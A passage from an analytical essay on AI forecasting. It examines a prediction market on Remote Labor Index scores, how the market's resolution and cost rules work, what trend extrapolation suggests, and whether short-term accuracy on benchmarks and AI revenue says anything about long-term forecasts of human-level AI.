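The median was about 30%, and traders put the chance of a score of 40% or more at about one in three. They expected the record to rise roughly sevenfold within eleven months.

The market could now settle on either of two scores. Its rules count only results that Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety release. In late October, before Fable 5.2 came out, Scale Labs had Opus 5.5 in first place with 21.25%. Its scores for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 match the ones in Anthropic's table, so those results are official. Anthropic also lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which would make 40–50% the winning band, but that score will count only if it appears in an official release too.

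A small disagreement over grading could change the winning band. A score of 41.3% means 99 accepted projects, and 40% means 96. If official evaluators accepted 95 projects instead of 99, the score would be 39.6%.

Traders' record depends heavily on this ruling. They gave a 33% chance that the best score would reach 40%, which gives them a Brier score of 0.45 if the answer is yes and 0.11 if it is no. They also gave about a 74% chance that the best score would reach 20%. Opus 5.5 has already passed that level, so their Brier score for that forecast is about 0.07 however the ruling goes.

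The rules also limit what the agent may spend. The limit depends on how many projects the agent completes. Manifold starts with the prices people charged for the cheapest projects, up to the same number as the agent completed. For every project the agent failed, it then adds the price of the most expensive one in that cheap group. Suppose the cheapest 99 projects cost $80 on average and the most expensive of them costs $150. The limit for all 240 projects would be

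99 × $80 + 141 × $150 = $29,070,

or about $121 per project. An agent that spent $150 on every project would exceed it, even though its work was good enough. The $80 and $150 are invented, but half of the index's projects cost $200 or less, so the true limit can't be more than $200 per project. Anthropic's table doesn't give Fable 5.2's spending.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision. Lifland may also include a model released in 2026 but graded later, and may lower or reject a score if the model had seen the projects in training.

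The traders' median forecast of 30% can be compared with a simple trend. The best score rose from 2.5% at the end of October 2025 to 4.17% about three and a half months later. Continuing that rise in a straight line gives about 9% for the end of 2026, and continuing it in log-odds gives about 18%, though both projections rest on a difference of only four projects. The log-odds projection will have been closer than the traders' median if 21.25% remains the best official score, but the traders will have been closer if 41.3% becomes official.

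Traders on another Manifold market bet on when the score will reach 80%. In late March 2026, when the best score was still 4.17%, they gave a 65% chance to 2027, 19% to 2028 and 9% to 2026. The log-odds trend's central estimate, late May 2027, also falls in the year they thought most likely.

The market deserves little weight, however. Only seven people had traded on it, and it still gave 2025 a 2% chance, although that year had ended with the record below 5%. Its 9% for 2026 was more than twice the 4% that the larger market had given to almost the same event seven weeks earlier. Traders could have profited by correcting either mistake, but with so little play money at stake, nobody had done so.

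### Errors about ability and errors about use

Forecasters have made different mistakes about what AI can do and about what people do with it. Participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated benchmark scores three years ahead. The AI Digest participants were mostly close on benchmark scores one year ahead, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and put public concern at more than three times its actual level. The two groups answered different questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that forecasters have learned to predict benchmarks.

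Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. From the correct starting point, the same growth would have given

3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $21.8 billion.

The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the $14.4 billion miss. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a single year, when many participants had expected it to double or triple. Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) with revenue for the whole year, but found little sign of this in their written reasons. Anyone who multiplied the survey's starting figure would have avoided this confusion anyway.

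Cotra underestimated revenue by nearly as much, forecasting about $17 billion, but overestimated almost every benchmark score, whereas the median participant underestimated four of the five. If revenue measures usefulness, AI became useful faster than either optimists or sceptics expected. That counts against a common view, which Epoch AI quotes from Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive as quickly as optimists expect but useful only as quickly as sceptics expect.

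AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of how useful AI is for remote work. It grew almost fivefold during 2025, yet at the end of the year the best agents failed more than 95% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Customers were paying for help with parts of their own work, such as drafting text or writing code, and didn't need an agent that could finish a freelance project alone. It would have been wrong to infer from the sales figures that AI was replacing freelancers on whole projects, or from the low index scores that few people would pay for AI.

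Public concern went the other way. Some participants who expected concern to exceed 5% thought job losses would alarm people within the year. They may have expected the losses too early, or they may have been right about AI's abilities but overestimated how quickly voters would rank technology above the economy or immigration. The survey had no question about jobs, so it can't show which explanation is right.

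### Does short-term accuracy support anyone's long-term dates?

The AI Digest participants were about right on benchmarks, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that their HLMI forecasts are right, though the AI Futures Project noted that the results would "naively" suggest that the world is on course for HLMI in 2030. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, with average scores of 0.059 and −0.014. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and could easily be due to chance.

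Forecasters who expect HLMI at very different times can expect the same benchmark scores, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who differ mainly over how well benchmarks track progress towards HLMI. Suppose one forecaster expects HLMI in 2030 and another in 2045, and both gave a 30% chance to the FrontierMath result that occurred. An observer should then multiply the odds between them by 0.30 / 0.30, which leaves the odds unchanged. If the second forecaster had given that result only a 10% chance, the odds would triple in favour of the first.

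People who forecast earlier dates tended to predict higher scores, including on FrontierMath, so the benchmarks could have favoured one side. The 2025 results did not favour either side much.

A good individual record is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the AI Digest survey, Cotra overestimated almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue, but still came third because the ranking depends on how everyone else did. Among the AI Futures Project's staff, who tend to expect HLMI early, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, but these results include only staff who chose to share their names. The survey also had just 11 questions, and several depended on the same year of progress in the same few models.

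In the 2022 tournament, correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk were close to zero. This test was limited because its accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and weapons as well as AI, and its long-term questions were mainly about catastrophe rather than when AI would match people at work.

The AI questions alone are more informative. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. The superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, which it did, so they have good reason to doubt their 1%. But this doesn't show that the experts' 9% is right, and the true figure could be much higher.

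Four months of discussion didn't bring the two groups together either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed its forecasts much, although the tournament rewarded people for persuading others.

Short-term results can support one long-term forecast over another only if the two forecasts also differ in the short term. Imagine two forecasters who both expect a Remote Labor Index score of 80% in 2027. One thinks clients will hand most such projects to AI within a year. The other thinks it will take a decade, partly because, as Brand and Burnham argue, high scores on self-contained tasks don't mean that AI can do whole jobs. A score of 80% would make both look accurate. Clients' spending on human freelancers in 2028, for the same kinds of project, would start to show which of them was right.
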